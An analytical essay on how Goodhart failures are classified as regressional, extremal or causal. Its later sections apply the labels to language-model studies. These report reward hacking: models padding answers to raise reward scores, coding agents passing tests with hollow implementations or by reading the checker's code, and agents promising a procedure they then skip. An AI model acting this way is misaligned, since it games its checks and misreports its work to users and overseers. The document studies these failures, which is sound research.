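Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, examine a related case. Standard theories of causation assume that when someone sets a variable directly, the method doesn't affect the rest of the system. In their invented example, researchers study total cholesterol without knowing that it has two components, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A medium total can consist of high LDL and low HDL, or the reverse. A drug that produces the first combination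 gives patients an 80% chance of heart disease, and a drug that produces the second gives them a 10% chance. Without any drug, the chance is 61% among people with a medium total and 48% in the whole population.

A randomized trial of either drug would produce a clear result, but nothing in the trial would show that the result depended on how the drug changed the total. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that the honest answer to a question about the effect of a medium total is either the whole range, 10% to 80%, or "can't tell".

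The consequence for a Goodhart diagnosis is similar to that in the height example, although the two kinds of cholesterol make up the total, whereas the disorder is a cause of height and not part of it. Suppose a doctor aims for a medium total and more patients fall ill. An analyst who doesn't know about the two components might conclude that cholesterol works differently at the values the drug produced, and call the failure extremal. An analyst who knows about them would say that the drug changed the total through the wrong component, and call the failure causal.

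### Curves that belong to a mixture

Demographers have met the same problem with death rates and divorce rates. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) shows how a population can follow a curve that none of its members follow. In one example, 95% of couples face a risk of divorce that grows steadily with time, and the other 5% never divorce. The divorce rate among couples who are still married rises at first, because most of them face the growing risk. It later falls, because many of those couples have divorced and the ones who never divorce make up a larger share of those still married. No couple's risk ever falls, although the curve seems to show that marriages become riskier for some years and then safer.

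Whether this matters depends on how someone uses the curve. A bank that prefers to lend to couples who have been married for a very long time is selecting couples, and those couples do have a low divorce rate. But if a government pays struggling couples to stay together until they have passed the peak, expecting the danger to be over, their risk will keep growing in the meantime and many will still divorce later. Vaupel and Yashin warn that taking population patterns at face value can lead to bad policy when an intervention depends on how individuals respond.

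A bend can occur without a hidden group. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, an instrument reads too low above its design tolerance because its behavior really changes. An analyst could add a variable for whether the wind exceeds the tolerance, but the change would still occur at the same wind speed, whatever caused the wind. In the disorder graph, by contrast, a person can exceed a height of 4 without losing any ability if the height has a cause other than the disorder. An analyst who suspects a hidden group can therefore look for cases that reached the same proxy value through different causes.

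### Ignored causes and two different models

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate mistakes about causes with diagrams in which dashed arrows show the true causal path and dotted arrows show the path the optimizer assumes. The optimizer may ignore a shared cause, assuming that the goal and the metric are linked directly or by a chain when some variable X causes both. It may ignore an intermediary, a step between goal and metric that adds noise. Or it may ignore an additional cause, where X affects either the metric or the goal alongside the link the optimizer already knows about.

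As with the misread answer sheets, they call the failure from an additional cause X regressional if X has the distribution that the optimizer assumed for the error, and extremal otherwise. If X "contains some nonlinearity", they call the extremal failure a change in regime instead of model insufficiency.

Wadlow's disorder doesn't fit neatly into any of these diagrams, because it is a shared cause of height and ability, but height itself also affects ability. Under the rule for additional causes, a scout who assumed normal noise would have an extremal failure, because a condition that one person in 1,000 has is far from normally distributed.

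The rule fails for a better-informed scout who knows that one player in 1,000 has a hidden condition that lowers ability by 4 points, but doesn't know that the condition makes people tall. This scout's assumed error has exactly the right distribution across the population, so the rule gives the label "regressional". Yet the scout still predicts an ability of 2.5 at a height of 5, where the true average is −1.5. The rule works only if the assumed error matches the true error's distribution at every value of the proxy as well as overall. Manheim and Garrabrant seem to assume this match in their equations for an additional cause, but it fails whenever the ignored cause also affects the proxy.

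Manheim and Garrabrant draw the line between extremal and causal failure differently when a shared cause is ignored. In the school example, reading at home causes both test scores and later skill, and the score itself has no effect. Among children who read the same amount at home, score and skill are unrelated. If a reading club admits only children with a particular level of home reading, its members' scores can't be used to predict their skill. Manheim and Garrabrant say this resembles an extremal failure, because selection has moved into a different regime. The earlier campaign that brought every child to one level of home reading made the scores equally useless, but that failure is causal, even though the two groups of children could have identical records.

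These labels mix the model the optimizer used to make its choice with the model the analyst uses to explain the outcome, and an analyst needs to keep the two apart. Suppose a scout who believes that performance rises linearly with height signs a player with a height of 5, and the player is hopeless. A statistician who has only heights and match results will find a bend in the curve and call it a change in regime. A doctor who also has the player's medical file will see a disorder and call it an ignored cause. They agree about what the scout believed, but their labels differ because their own models differ.

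If the doctor's graph stays the same but the scout knew about the disorder, expected poor play and signed the player to sell tickets, the doctor can't say that the scout ignored a cause. Wadlow himself toured with the Ringling Brothers Circus and promoted a shoe company. Both employers wanted a very tall man and got one, so there was no gap between proxy and goal.

The optimizer's model explains why it made a choice, but the next scout needs the best causal graph available, including variables the first scout didn't know about. A label such as "model insufficiency" describes the difference between these two models, so it can change when either model changes.

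### Whether a causal failure needs a mistake

As the case of the private tutor showed, Manheim's 2018 post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* says that a causal failure requires a mistake, whereas his paper with Garrabrant from the same year says that it doesn't. The post adds that a mistaken causal structure can lead to regressional or extremal failure, which it distinguishes from causal failure.

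The paper is not entirely consistent either. A later passage traces causal failures to "mistaken or missing understanding of causal effects, or simple lack of foresight."

The paper's windmill example can test all three statements. Suppose a survey finds an average wind of 10 metres per second along a ridge, and each turbine built there slows the wind along the whole ridge by 0.1 metres per second. A turbine's power grows with the cube of the wind speed. With 20 turbines, the wind drops to 8 metres per second, and each turbine produces only 51% of the power predicted from the survey (0.8³). Forty turbines would produce less in total than 20, since each would run at 22% of the predicted power.

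A developer might know all this, calculate the output of 20 turbines correctly, and build them because no other land is available. The survey would then no longer describe the ridge, so the old link between surveyed wind and power would have collapsed. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect by such a collapse, so under their definition the paper is right that one can occur without anyone misunderstanding anything.

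A second developer, who has never considered that turbines slow the wind, builds 20 and gets about half the expected power. If "failure" means a disappointed expectation, the post is right that a mistake is always involved. The mistake here is a missing arrow in the developer's causal model, from turbines to wind speed. The resulting failure is plainly causal, so a mistaken causal structure can produce failures other than regressional and extremal ones.

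An investor can make the same mistake without building anything, by buying the existing wind farm that had the fastest wind in its original survey. Developers like windy ridges, so the farms with the fastest surveyed winds also tend to have the most turbines, and the purchase disappoints. Because the investor only selected, the failure is regressional or extremal. This fits the post's claim about mistaken structures and also the paper, which limits that claim to optimizers that select. The post omits this limit, and restoring it removes most of the contradiction.

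The post separates an optimizer that misunderstands the existing structure from one whose action changes the structure. In its example of the second, planners campaign against birds that eat crops, overlooking that the birds also eat other pests. But the birds ate those pests before the campaign began. The planners' graph lacked the arrows from birds to pests and from pests to crops, and killing the birds revealed the omission. This looks like a mistake about the existing structure, and the failure is causal because the planners killed birds instead of, say, choosing to farm where there were few.

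A reader of the post asked Manheim whether a true causal failure happens when an AI, in changing the world, takes its causal model "outside its domain of validity". Manheim agreed that it does. But an extremal failure is also defined by leaving the region where a relationship holds. The causal version seems to differ only in that the AI's own action causes the departure from that region.

The reader also asked whether this happens only when the AI's causal model is worse than the humans'. Manheim partly agreed, but gave an example in which the AI's model may be better. A person asks for a glass of water without knowing that heavy water exists. The AI knows that water comes in two forms and supplies equal amounts of each, and the harm takes months to appear. The request has the same flaw as a target for total cholesterol, because it specifies a total but not its components. If the AI is the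 optimizer, its graph may contain no mistake, and the misunderstanding is the requester's.

### Thresholds and common causes

In the windmill example too, an analyst can easily switch between the extremal and causal labels by changing which variables the graph includes. Someone who treats the number of turbines as a proxy for total power will find that power rises, peaks at about 25 turbines and then falls, which is a textbook extremal pattern. Adding wind speed to the graph shows how each turbine takes power from the others, which makes the causal label more natural. Manheim and Garrabrant say that extreme interventions can do less good than moderate ones in causal failures as well, so a reversal doesn't favour either label.

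The classification of AI coding agents' failures in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) has the same overlap. The paper defines an extremal failure as one where optimizing past a threshold makes the true objective worse, and a causal failure as one where the proxy and the objective share a cause that optimizing the proxy doesn't affect. In its extremal example, an agent told to maximize test coverage writes trivial tests that run every line of code but check none of the logic. In its causal example, an agent told to add unit tests writes passing tests without the careful work that normally makes tests a sign of correct code.

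These failures are very similar. If the causal model includes a variable for careful work, both failures are causal, because both agents produced tests without careful work. Without that variable, an analyst sees only that coverage and correctness are correlated in ordinary projects but not when coverage is pushed to its maximum, which sounds extremal. Both definitions can fit the same case because the extremal definition concerns how extreme the proxy's value is, while the causal definition concerns how the proxy reached that value. In discussing the adversarial category, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that categories defined in different terms are hard to prove mutually exclusive. The objection applies here too.

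### Structure, function and randomness

Convergence Analysis, the research organisation behind the typology of structure, function and randomness, tried to avoid this overlap by defining each category as an error about the same causal graph. Each variable in the graph has a rule that combines its causes with its own random term. An agent must know which variables and arrows exist before it can learn the rules, and it must know the rules at least roughly before it can learn how the random terms are distributed.

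*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* also distinguishes three reasons the agent's graph may be wrong. The agent may have learned it incorrectly, the world may have changed after the agent learned it but before the agent acted, or the graph may have been accurate until the agent's own action had effects that it did not include. A scout who fits a straight line to height and has never heard of the disorder is an example of the first, and the developer who overlooked the slowing of the wind is an example of the third.

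The typology makes a strong claim about that last group, which is that nobody can, strictly speaking, change a causal graph by acting on its variables. If an action seems to break the graph, the graph was missing a variable on which some of its rules depended. For the wind farm, the missing variable is the number of turbines. Once it is in the graph, the survey describes the wind with no turbines, and the rule for wind speed includes how much each turbine reduces it. Building 20 turbines then changes that variable's value but none of the rules.

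This claim is compatible with the definition of do(M = m), which deletes the arrows into M. The deletion is part of the procedure for working out an intervention's effects, and it leaves every other rule unchanged. The claim therefore seems correct for a graph that includes everything the action could affect, but few people who build wind farms or manage schools have such a graph. Manheim and Garrabrant's statement that an action changes the causal structure is a fair description of the smaller graph that a developer would use.

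The typology also defines failure more narrowly than Manheim and Garrabrant do. A Goodhart failure occurs only if the result falls short of the agent's expectations and the agent then sees that it should have acted differently. The developer who predicted the slower wind does not experience a Goodhart failure under this definition. Neither does a developer who was surprised by the low output but would still have built the same 20 turbines.

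Its version of a regressional failure has a different graph from the one that Garrabrant's examples suggest. In the standard case, an intervention affects the target, and the target affects the measure. A regressional failure occurs when the intervention also has a direct arrow to the measure:

- intervention → target → measure
- intervention → measure

Convergence Analysis identifies Garrabrant's "noise" with this direct arrow. The noise can't be one of the random terms, because nothing in the graph causes them and so no intervention can affect them.

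At the school, a reading programme that teaches both reading and test technique has this graph. The typology calls the resulting failure regressional, but Manheim and Garrabrant would call the part due to test technique causal, because the school raised scores by a route that bypasses skill. The prize for high scorers fits the graph less well, because awarding it doesn't affect anyone's luck on a test they have already taken. To draw the direct arrow, an analyst has to treat the choice of winner as an intervention on "the winner's luck", much as the owner of the empty inbox could treat setting up a filter as a selection among plans.

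The typology treats extremal failures as errors about function, which fits the curve graph. There, the scout knew that height affects ability and was wrong only about the shape of the rule. But in the disorder graph, the scout made an error about structure by overlooking a variable. The rule the scout did know, half a point of ability for each unit of height, was correct.

One of the typology's own examples raises the same difficulty. People once believed that health follows a U-shaped curve in which light drinkers do better than people who never drink. The typology lists this among errors about function. But researchers flattened the first part of the curve after observing that many people who don't drink have a history of alcohol abuse, which affects both whether they drink now and how healthy they are. They corrected the curve by adding a shared cause to the causal graph.

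## How studies of language models have labelled their failures

Many reward models have given long answers high scores, so a language model trained to earn such scores may write longer answers that are no better. Researchers have labelled this failure both extremal and causal.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimizing a proxy affects the goal it stands for. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated the score of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the truth. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. The gold model's score is the goal here, and a smaller model's score is the proxy.

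They optimized the proxy in two ways, by keeping the best of n answers ("best-of-n" sampling) and by reinforcement learning. The language models were from the GPT-3 family and far weaker than current ones, so the exact numbers matter less today than how the researchers interpreted them.

With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original:

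- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

A score of zero is the original model's average. A higher α makes the gold score climb faster, and a higher β makes it turn down sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

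### From the curves to the labels

Gao and colleagues label these results by starting from the regressional formula for normal noise, in which the goal rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so they interpret the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional failure.

This formula cannot explain the downturn, because under it the gold score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues say that either the noise has a different distribution or another kind of failure is involved. They expect the downturn to be mostly extremal, because the proxies were trained on the original model's answers and optimization produces answers unlike those. If so, β mainly measures extremal failure. Larger proxies had a lower β, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that larger proxies are more robust.

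The shape of the curves isn't enough to establish these labels. Independent noise with rare large errors or a heavy tail could also explain the rise and fall, as with the school's misread answer sheets. But if the gold score under best-of-n fell below its starting point of zero, such noise could not be the whole explanation.

Whether this check is feasible depends on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. If the gold score peaked at n = 10, the fitted curve would cross zero at about n = 740, which is easy to test, but a peak at n = 1,000 would put the crossing at about 50 billion answers.

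For reinforcement learning, the amount of regressional failure even depends on the unit of KL divergence. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, α is the gold score at d = 1, and the point where d equals 1 depends on the unit. Suppose that, with KL measured in nats, the proxy score is d and the gold score is d × (0.7 − 0.2 log d). The gap between the slopes is then 30% of the proxy's slope. With KL measured in bits, the same curve gives a gap of 26%. The best-of-n curve doesn't have this problem, because its α is the slope at d = 0.

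KL divergence is also an awkward way to define the ordinary range, because an analyst would have to set a different limit for each optimization method. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to make it start falling. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead.

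### Answer length under two labels

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal failure. In their extremal example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, but beyond some length extra words stop helping. In their causal example, length and quality are correlated because informative answers tend to be both long and good. The proxy again learns to reward length, and optimization produces longer answers of the same quality.

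The graphs behind the two examples are different:

- extremal: length → quality, length → proxy score
- causal: quality ← informativeness → length → proxy score

In the extremal graph, the arrow from length to quality stops having an effect beyond a certain length. The causal graph has no arrow from length to quality. Both graphs can produce the same training data, and both predict that a model that pads its answers far enough will raise its proxy score without improving quality. But making a short answer slightly longer improves it only in the extremal graph.

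A third graph has no variable for length:

- regressional: quality → proxy score ← noise

Gao and colleagues describe causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure and expect the two to look much alike in their data. Length in the causal graph, like noise, raises the proxy score without affecting quality. If length accounts for a constant share of the rise in proxy score, the gold score rises by a constant fraction of that rise, just as it would with noise. So some of what they attribute to regressional failure could be causal.

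Their causal example fits reinforcement learning better than best-of-n. In the causal graph, the original model's long answers are more informative on average, so selecting on length would raise quality, although they say it would not. Likewise, choosing high scorers found better readers when home reading caused both score and skill. The failure occurs only when somebody makes an answer longer without making it more informative.

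Best-of-n doesn't change the answers it chooses from, so by Garrabrant's test it can't produce a causal failure. The gold score still rose and then fell under best-of-n, and that fall must come from extremal failure or unusual noise. Only the reinforcement learning results could include causal failure. If they included much of it, reinforcement learning should have had a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score. It did at first, but it later reached a higher peak, so the comparison gives little support to a large causal component.

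### Experiments that change the length

Correlations between length and preference can't show which graph is right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model told to favour longer answers matches about 57% of human choices in each of two datasets. This result is compatible with either graph. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes length bias to spurious correlations in the training data, as in the causal graph. By contrast, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for long ones, and leaves open whether human preference is independent of length.

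A better test is to change an answer's length and nothing else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used the language model GPT-4o to rewrite answers this way, but the model also tended to fix typos and tidy the formatting, which affects the score. They therefore had it rewrite each answer twice, for example by lengthening the answer and then shortening it again, and compared the two rewrites. Both contain the incidental improvements, so these should cancel out.

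One of the paper's examples is an answer about the history of shooter games. A reward model scored it 0.117 as written, 0.155 after GPT-4o lengthened it and 0.147 after GPT-4o shortened it again. Lengthening appears to add 0.038, but most of that gain remains after the shortening, so length accounts for only about 0.007. Across the eight examples printed in the paper, the average effect of length is about 0.019 if measured between the original and the first rewrite, but only 0.002 if measured between the two rewrites.

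Reber and colleagues also tested several leading reward models on larger datasets. The effect of length was much smaller with their method than in a simple comparison of long and short answers, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Their method assumes that GPT-4o makes the same incidental changes whether it lengthens or shortens an answer, which may not be exactly true.

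Their result is a problem for both labels that Gao and colleagues illustrate with length, because the extremal and causal graphs each have an arrow from length to the proxy score. If that arrow is weak, long answers score well mainly because of other features they tend to have, and padding would raise a language model's score very little.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same double rewriting and also asked people which version they preferred. The questions were 100 from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and three people judged each pair. On average, four reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of cases, but people preferred it in only 33.7%. This favours the causal graph, because the extra words raised the proxy score more often than not, while people usually thought they made the answer worse.

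This result warrants caution because the judges were unanimous on only about one in six of the pairs that had a clear majority. The rewriting may also have changed more than length. In one example, it added phrases such as "cardiovascular system functionality" to a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise, and readers may have disliked the jargon.

The source of the reward models' bias toward length is also unclear. In the causal graph, it comes from a positive correlation between length and human choice in the training data. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found about the same correlation in a sample of that data as in their rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version.

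The effect of length also differs between reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where they could vary an answer's length and keep it correct. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one of about 184 words, using concise correct answers that averaged 171 words and verbose ones that averaged 477. A model with no length bias would do equally well with both versions, but none of the five did. An older model favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to prefer a wrong answer. Developers had trained the newer models on data curated to remove the preference for length.

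If correctness is the goal, these results fit the causal graph, because length affects the score but not correctness. But 477 words is long for a solution to a school mathematics problem, so an analyst could also say that the reward models scored these solutions wrongly because few in their training data were that long, which would be an extremal failure.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, found a different pattern among lawyers. They told a language model to produce legal documents of excellent, good or intermediate quality, and practising lawyers compared the documents in pairs. The lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but that document was usually also longer. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the document of lower intended quality to reverse which was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the original advantage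 was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it.

That estimate implies that the lawyers slightly preferred the lower-quality document when it was longer. Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily a bias, because good legal work often covers more exceptions and so takes more words.

Bharadwaj's judges seem to have disliked extra length, while the lawyers seem to have liked it. One likely reason is that the two teams added length in different ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues told the rewriter to change nothing except length, but a regenerated legal document could contain more substance. Length is therefore like total cholesterol in the example from Spirtes and Scheines, since the effect of changing it depends on which component somebody changes. A graph can show this with separate variables for detail and padding:

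- quality ← detail → length ← padding
- length → proxy score

In this graph, padding produces a causal failure. Adding detail improves the answer, at least until readers lose patience. A failure beyond that point would be extremal.

None of these experiments can show where such a point lies, because each compares a shorter version with a longer one. Finding it would require adding useful detail in several steps and checking when people stop preferring the result. The evidence so far supports the causal label for padding in reward models that still reward it, but gives little basis for deciding whether the extremal label is ever right for length.

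### Agents that pass tests without doing the work

Labels for coding agents' failures vary in a similar way. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* labels one of its two near-identical test-writing examples extremal and the other causal. It also labels several categories of failure from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of runs in which agents passed automatic checks without doing the task as intended. It labels "hollow implementation" (2,243 runs) as extremal and "constraint loophole", in which an agent satisfies the letter of a specification but not its intent, as causal.

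The extremal label is hard to apply to a check that an agent can only pass or fail. An honest run passes too, so its proxy value is the same as that of a hollow one. The runs differ in how they reached that value:

- work → correct program → pass
- shortcut → pass

The shortcut raises the proxy without acting on the goal, which suggests a causal failure. The extremal label fits better when the proxy is measured on a scale, such as the percentage of code the tests cover.

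*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* calls a failure adversarial only when an optimizer "actively exploits" the gap between proxy and goal. One example is an agent that reads the checker's code to find the expected output. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, hollow implementations could also be adversarial if the coding agent counts as a second agent, but neither failure is adversarial if the agent counts as the user's tool. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, so they did not expect adversarial failures in their experiments.

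The paper also departs from the usual definition of regressional failure, defining it as failure in which the correlation between proxy and goal degrades under optimization. Its example is an agent that is told to make code fast and makes it unmaintainable. This failure would be extremal under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, because the link between speed and quality breaks only under hard optimization.

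Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gives the regressional label to a failure much like the hollow implementations. An agent promises to follow a procedure, such as opening fifty files one at a time, and then doesn't follow it. Shin traces this to training that rewards what a model writes but cannot observe what it does. The implied graph has two branches:

- training → text → reward
- training → behaviour → value to the user

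Shin's label fits if behaviour varies at random among models that earn the same reward. Behaviour is then noise in the equation for the goal, like the good teachers and long illnesses that affected pupils' reading but not their September scores. Shin's theorem describes this situation. By the theorem, as long as behaviour varies, for any model with the highest possible reward there is another that earns the same reward and has more value to the user.

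But the theorem shows only that the reward doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad, not why behaviour would be consistently bad. In 60 sessions with a plain request to check the files, Shin's six models never opened them one at a time. When Shin removed the tools that allowed a shortcut, the models followed the procedure about 75% of the time. This suggests that the shortcut was attractive in itself, and Shin also lists this temptation as a cause. If training taught the models to make promises without teaching them to keep them, it raised the proxy by a route that bypassed the goal, and the failure is causal.

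### What counts as the goal

The label also depends on what the analyst names as the goal. Gao and colleagues use the gold model's score. They acknowledge that their experiment doesn't capture the further gap between that score and what people want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Changing the goal can change the label for the same answer. The gold model calculates its score from the text, so it may itself reward length up to a point. If it does, and the gold score is the goal, a proxy that rewards length is right up to that point and wrong beyond it, so the failure is extremal. If the goal is instead what people want, and padding never helps them, the failure is causal. The two examples that Gao and colleagues give could therefore describe the same padded answer judged against different goals.

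Going by the figures from Bharadwaj and colleagues, extra length would improve the goal in about 60% of cases if the goal were set by a gold model that behaved like the reward models they tested, but in about 34% if the goal were people's own preferences.

Human preference can itself be a proxy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the answers to clinical questions that won pairwise comparisons were longer and tended to be rated less safe. A reward model that predicted these preferences perfectly would have no Goodhart failure if preference were the goal, but it could fail badly if the goal were patients' safety.

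Yang and colleagues compared two ways of judging legal documents. Lawyers either scored documents against a checklist written by experts or chose the better of two. Yang and colleagues point out that each method is itself a definition of quality, so they defined quality by the instructions given to the language model instead. The document of higher intended quality came out ahead in 54.2% of comparisons when lawyers used the checklist and 66.9% when they chose between two documents. With intended quality as the goal, the checklist looks like the worse proxy. An analyst who took the checklist as the goal would say that the lawyers' preferences were the faulty measure.

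### Agreement between labellers

No published study seems to have asked several people to sort the same failures into the four categories. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* proposed a simpler project, in which somebody would collect known examples from lists of AI systems that exploited their specifications and from Wikipedia's article on perverse incentives, then place each one in the taxonomy. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* suggests, as future work, labelling every run in Terminal-Wrench.

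Studies of reward models report how often judges agree, but on questions other than why a model failed. Yang and colleagues found that a lawyer's choice of the better document matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66% of the time. People who agree on which document is better could still disagree about why a reward model chose the other one.

One person labelling a list of examples could check whether every failure fits the taxonomy, but not whether others would choose the same labels. A study with several labellers could give them all the same definitions and descriptions, and give half of them a causal graph as well. If the people with the graph agreed with each other much more often than the rest did, that would be good evidence that the rest had disagreed because they imagined different graphs. Everyone would need the same definitions because published ones differ, as they do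 for regressional failure. The researchers would also have to allow for chance agreement, since two people guessing at random among four categories agree a quarter of the time.

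## Whether the categories describe the world or the model

If a shared causal graph did make labellers agree, this could be because the graph contained facts they needed to recognise the failure, or because their labels only ever described the graph. *Goodhart Taxonomy* introduces the four categories as "mechanisms through which proxy measures break", which implies that they exist in the world whatever graph anyone draws.

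The argument that they describe the model has three premises:

1. A label follows from a causal graph, an operation (selection or intervention) and an ordinary range.
2. The data that analysts usually have fit several graphs.
3. Even an analyst who knew every fact about a case would have to choose which variables to include and how finely to divide them.

If so, the argument goes, a label describes the analyst's modelling choices. All three premises are largely true, but each supports less than it seems to.

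### Labels relative to stated variables

The label given to a failure depends on the assumed causal graph. Typing a score of 4 into the school's records is a causal failure if skill causes the score, but not if the score decides a pupil's reading group. Once the variables are chosen, a statement about them can still be true or false, so the label isn't a matter of opinion.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) say in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that the choice of variables in a causal model is subjective, but that once the modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. For example, a head teacher who chooses skill and score as variables can't also choose whether typing in a higher score improves reading.

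Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a serious traffic accident. An engineer might blame the road design, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist a nearby pub and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. They consider each answer reasonable, and a model with suitable variables can represent any of them. The engineer can blame the road design without denying that the driver had been drinking.

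Goodhart labels seem to conflict more, because two analysts can divide the same shortfall into different amounts. Suppose that skill causes the score, the noise has variance 1 as before, and test technique accounts for 0.6 of that variance. Pupils selected for a score of 4 have an average skill of 2. An analyst whose model omits technique attributes the other 2 points to noise, while one whose model includes it attributes 1.2 points to technique and 0.8 to noise. The two analyses are compatible once each analyst defines "noise", because the first analyst's noise includes technique.

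The label also depends on which variable is the goal, and the arrows of a graph don't show that. In the forum discussion of selection and control, Demski remarked that a selection process gets some feedback, but that calling it the true goal or a proxy already requires interpreting the system's purpose, perhaps from how and why somebody set it up. For example, if the head teacher wanted only a good place in a league table, typing in high scores might fully achieve that goal.

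A head teacher's goal is a fact that other people can investigate. It is harder to say what the equivalent fact would be in Garrabrant's example of the taste for sugar, where calling the result a "failure" assumes that the goal is health and not pleasure.

### What experiments can settle

The school's records fit three causal graphs, but typing in scores and checking whether skill changes would show whether the score causes skill. Until that test is done, the head teacher can treat the correct graph as an unknown fact. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest representing this kind of uncertainty by assigning probabilities to causal models.

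Suppose the head gives a 50% chance to the graph in which skill causes the score, 30% to the one in which the score causes skill, and 20% to the one in which a common cause affects both. Typing in a 4 then has a 70% chance of being a causal failure, and the affected pupils' expected skill is 0.6 (30% of 2). If the head tries it on 25 pupils picked at random, their average skill in June will almost certainly be close to either 0 or 2, since the standard error is at most 0.2. The head was unsure of the label beforehand, but the head's beliefs did not determine which label was correct.

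Some experiments are impossible, especially after a failure has happened. Even though one of the causal graphs was right, an analyst may therefore never learn which one.

More seriously, an experiment on a badly chosen variable may not have a single result. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* returns to total cholesterol, where the effect of changing the total depends on which component a drug changes. This ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error, and the paper concludes that total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause in that study.

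### The choice of variables

Halpern and Hitchcock write that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables." In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers hadn't. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the shattering, the throws play identical roles and both count as causes. Only Suzy's throw counts as a cause once the modeller adds variables for whose rock hits the bottle.

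They conclude that anyone who wants to blame one cause rather than another needs a variable that would differ between the two cases. A lawyer might use which side of the body a bullet entered. An analyst who blames test technique rather than luck for a class's high scores could use scores from a second test in the same format, which technique would also raise but luck would not.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that adding a variable changes the verdict only if it changes the pattern of paths in the graph. Putting "questions finished" between skill and score leaves a single path, so typed scores remain a causal failure. Adding Wadlow's disorder to a graph of height and ability creates a new path to ability, so the label can change. Halpern and Hitchcock offered their suggestion as an intuition and said that nobody had yet worked out the exact conditions. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability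 of Causation* (2014) still describes the suggested rules of thumb for choosing variables as "certainly not definitive."

Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, objects to theories of causation whose verdicts change when somebody adds or removes an inessential variable. The objection concerns the causes of particular events, and diagnosing a particular failure also means identifying such causes. In one of Gallow's examples, a tax cut needs one more vote. Sammy votes for it, so Tammy, who would have voted for it if necessary, votes against it. Sammy caused the tax cut to pass and Tammy didn't, and this shouldn't depend on how many inessential steps the modeller includes between the vote and the result.

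Gallow offers a theory of causation whose verdicts stay the same when inessential variables are removed. But the modeller must also state which values of each variable are normal and which are departures, because two cases with the same equations can differ in their causes. An analyst of Goodhart failures similarly has to specify the ordinary range of values.

The number of values a variable can take also matters. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner with a stuck front door that opens only to a hard push. Two values, hard push or not, are enough to explain whether the door opens. If even a gentle push sets off the burglar alarm, the model needs a third value for a gentle push.

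The same is true of the school's misread answer sheets. If the school records only whether a score is above average, the pupils above average have a mean skill of 0.56, and choosing higher scores looks sound. If it also separates scores above 6, pupils who score between 0 and 6 have a mean skill of 0.56, and those who score above 6 have a mean skill of 0.13. An analyst who has only the two-valued variable cannot express an extremal failure.

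### Two descriptions of one school

Two sets of variables can describe the same system with different causal arrows. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends a result by Spirtes in which one causal system has two descriptions, each a translation of the other. This suggests that no set of causal variables is the correct one.

A simple case is to describe each pupil by score and discrepancy, where the discrepancy is the score minus skill, instead of by score and skill. Nothing is lost, because skill is the score minus the discrepancy. If skill causes the score, the two graphs are:

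- skill → score, with luck as the noise
- discrepancy → score, with skill as the noise

The operation do(score = 4) has opposite outcomes in the two graphs. In the graph with skill, it does not change skill, which averages 0, so the intervention fails completely. In the graph with the discrepancy, it does not change the discrepancy, so skill must equal 4 minus the discrepancy. Skill then averages 4, and the intervention succeeds completely.

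However, the notation refers to two different acts. To raise a score without changing the discrepancy, the school would have to teach each pupil exactly enough to offset that pupil's luck. Typing a 4 into the records leaves skill unchanged but changes the discrepancy, so in the second graph it changes both the score and the discrepancy. When calculated correctly, the average skill after typing is 0 in both graphs.

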